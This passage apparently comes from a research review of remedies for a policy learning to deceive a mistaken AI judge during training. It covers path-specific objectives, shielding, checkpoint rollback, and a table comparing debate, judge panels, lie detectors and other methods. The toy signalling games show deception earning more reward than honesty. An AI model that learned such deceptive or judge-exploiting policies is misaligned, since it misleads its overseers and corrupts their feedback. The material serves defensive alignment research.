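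Path-specific objectives remove part of the causal diagram during training. In the war game, they remove the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. The target then responds the same way whatever the signaller does, so the signaller can earn more only by doing what suits its type. It therefore learns the honest policy, which earns slightly less than deception in the full game.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and sends a report to the target, which has to guess the number. The signaller gets a reward if the guess is right, but one time in ten it can get a larger reward if the target guesses the next number up. The target does best to trust the reports, because they are true at least 90% of the time. If a right guess were worth 1 and the wrong guess with the larger reward were worth 2, a signaller that was always honest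 would average 1.0, while one that deceived the target whenever this earned more would average 1.1.

Cutting the arrow doesn't work in this game because the signaller's reports can no longer affect its reward, so it never learns to prefer one report to another. This stops the signaller from deceiving the target, but it also stops it from informing the target, which has no other source of information.

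Training on a judge's verdicts resembles the second game much more than the first. The verdict is usually the policy's whole reward, and the policy affects it only by giving an answer. If the answer couldn't influence the verdict, "350°F", "450°F" and gibberish would all get the same reward. Path-specific objectives could help only where the policy has another source of reward, such as a program that runs its code.

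Shielding allows influence but rejects deceptive policies. Training begins with a policy known to be safe. Whenever it finds a better one, a program checks every possible situation in the game against the three conditions for deception described earlier. If the new policy deceives in none of these situations, it replaces the old one. In both games, shielding found the best honest policy.

Checking every situation is possible when there are only six, but a language model can face far too many, so the researchers suggest checking a random sample. The check also has to establish what is true and what both the model and the judge believe. Experimenters who planted the judge's false belief know the truth, but developers using an ordinary judge usually don't. If they did, they could reward true answers directly.

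A rough but possibly practical approach is to run the tests of belief and intention on the policy after each stage of training and, if it fails, return to the last saved copy that passed. Experimenters would need to keep some tests out of this process, because choosing among many copies by their test results favours copies whose faults those tests happen to miss.

### Matching the remedy to the error

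Putting true examples in the prompt is the only remedy in the table that was tested on a judge deliberately made wrong about facts, and that judge had learned reversed labels. Egashira and colleagues also planted errors, but in a program that holds no beliefs. The other studies used judges' natural mistakes, simulated labellers or toy games, so the effect of these remedies on planted false beliefs can only be inferred from how they work.

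| Remedy | Judge error it can handle | Where it fails | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers first | Approving plausible mistakes on problems it can solve | Its own answer is the false belief | Natural errors in maths and code |
| Panel of judges | Possibly a false belief that most members don't share | Weaknesses that all members share | Natural errors in maths and code, mainly with a unanimous vote |
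| Debate | Mistakes that a critic can point out | Beliefs that survive argument, or a taste for long critiques | Natural errors in maths |
| Dropping criteria at random | Tricks that satisfy one criterion | Slows the decline without stopping it | Natural errors on medical and science questions |
| Correct checker at intervals | Errors that reward a habit compatible with right answers | Errors that reward a falsehood over the truth, unless checks are frequent | Rules planted in an arithmetic checker |
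| Lie detector during labelling | Approving lies that the detector can recognise | Falsehoods the original model believes, and unfamiliar data | Simulated labellers |
| Path-specific objectives | Errors the policy can exploit only by influencing the judge | The verdict is the only reward | Two toy games |
| Shielding | Any error that leads to deception, if the truth is known | Too many situations to check | Two toy games |
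| True examples in the prompt | Some false answers the policy has already learned | Many false answers remain | A judge with reversed labels on fruit |
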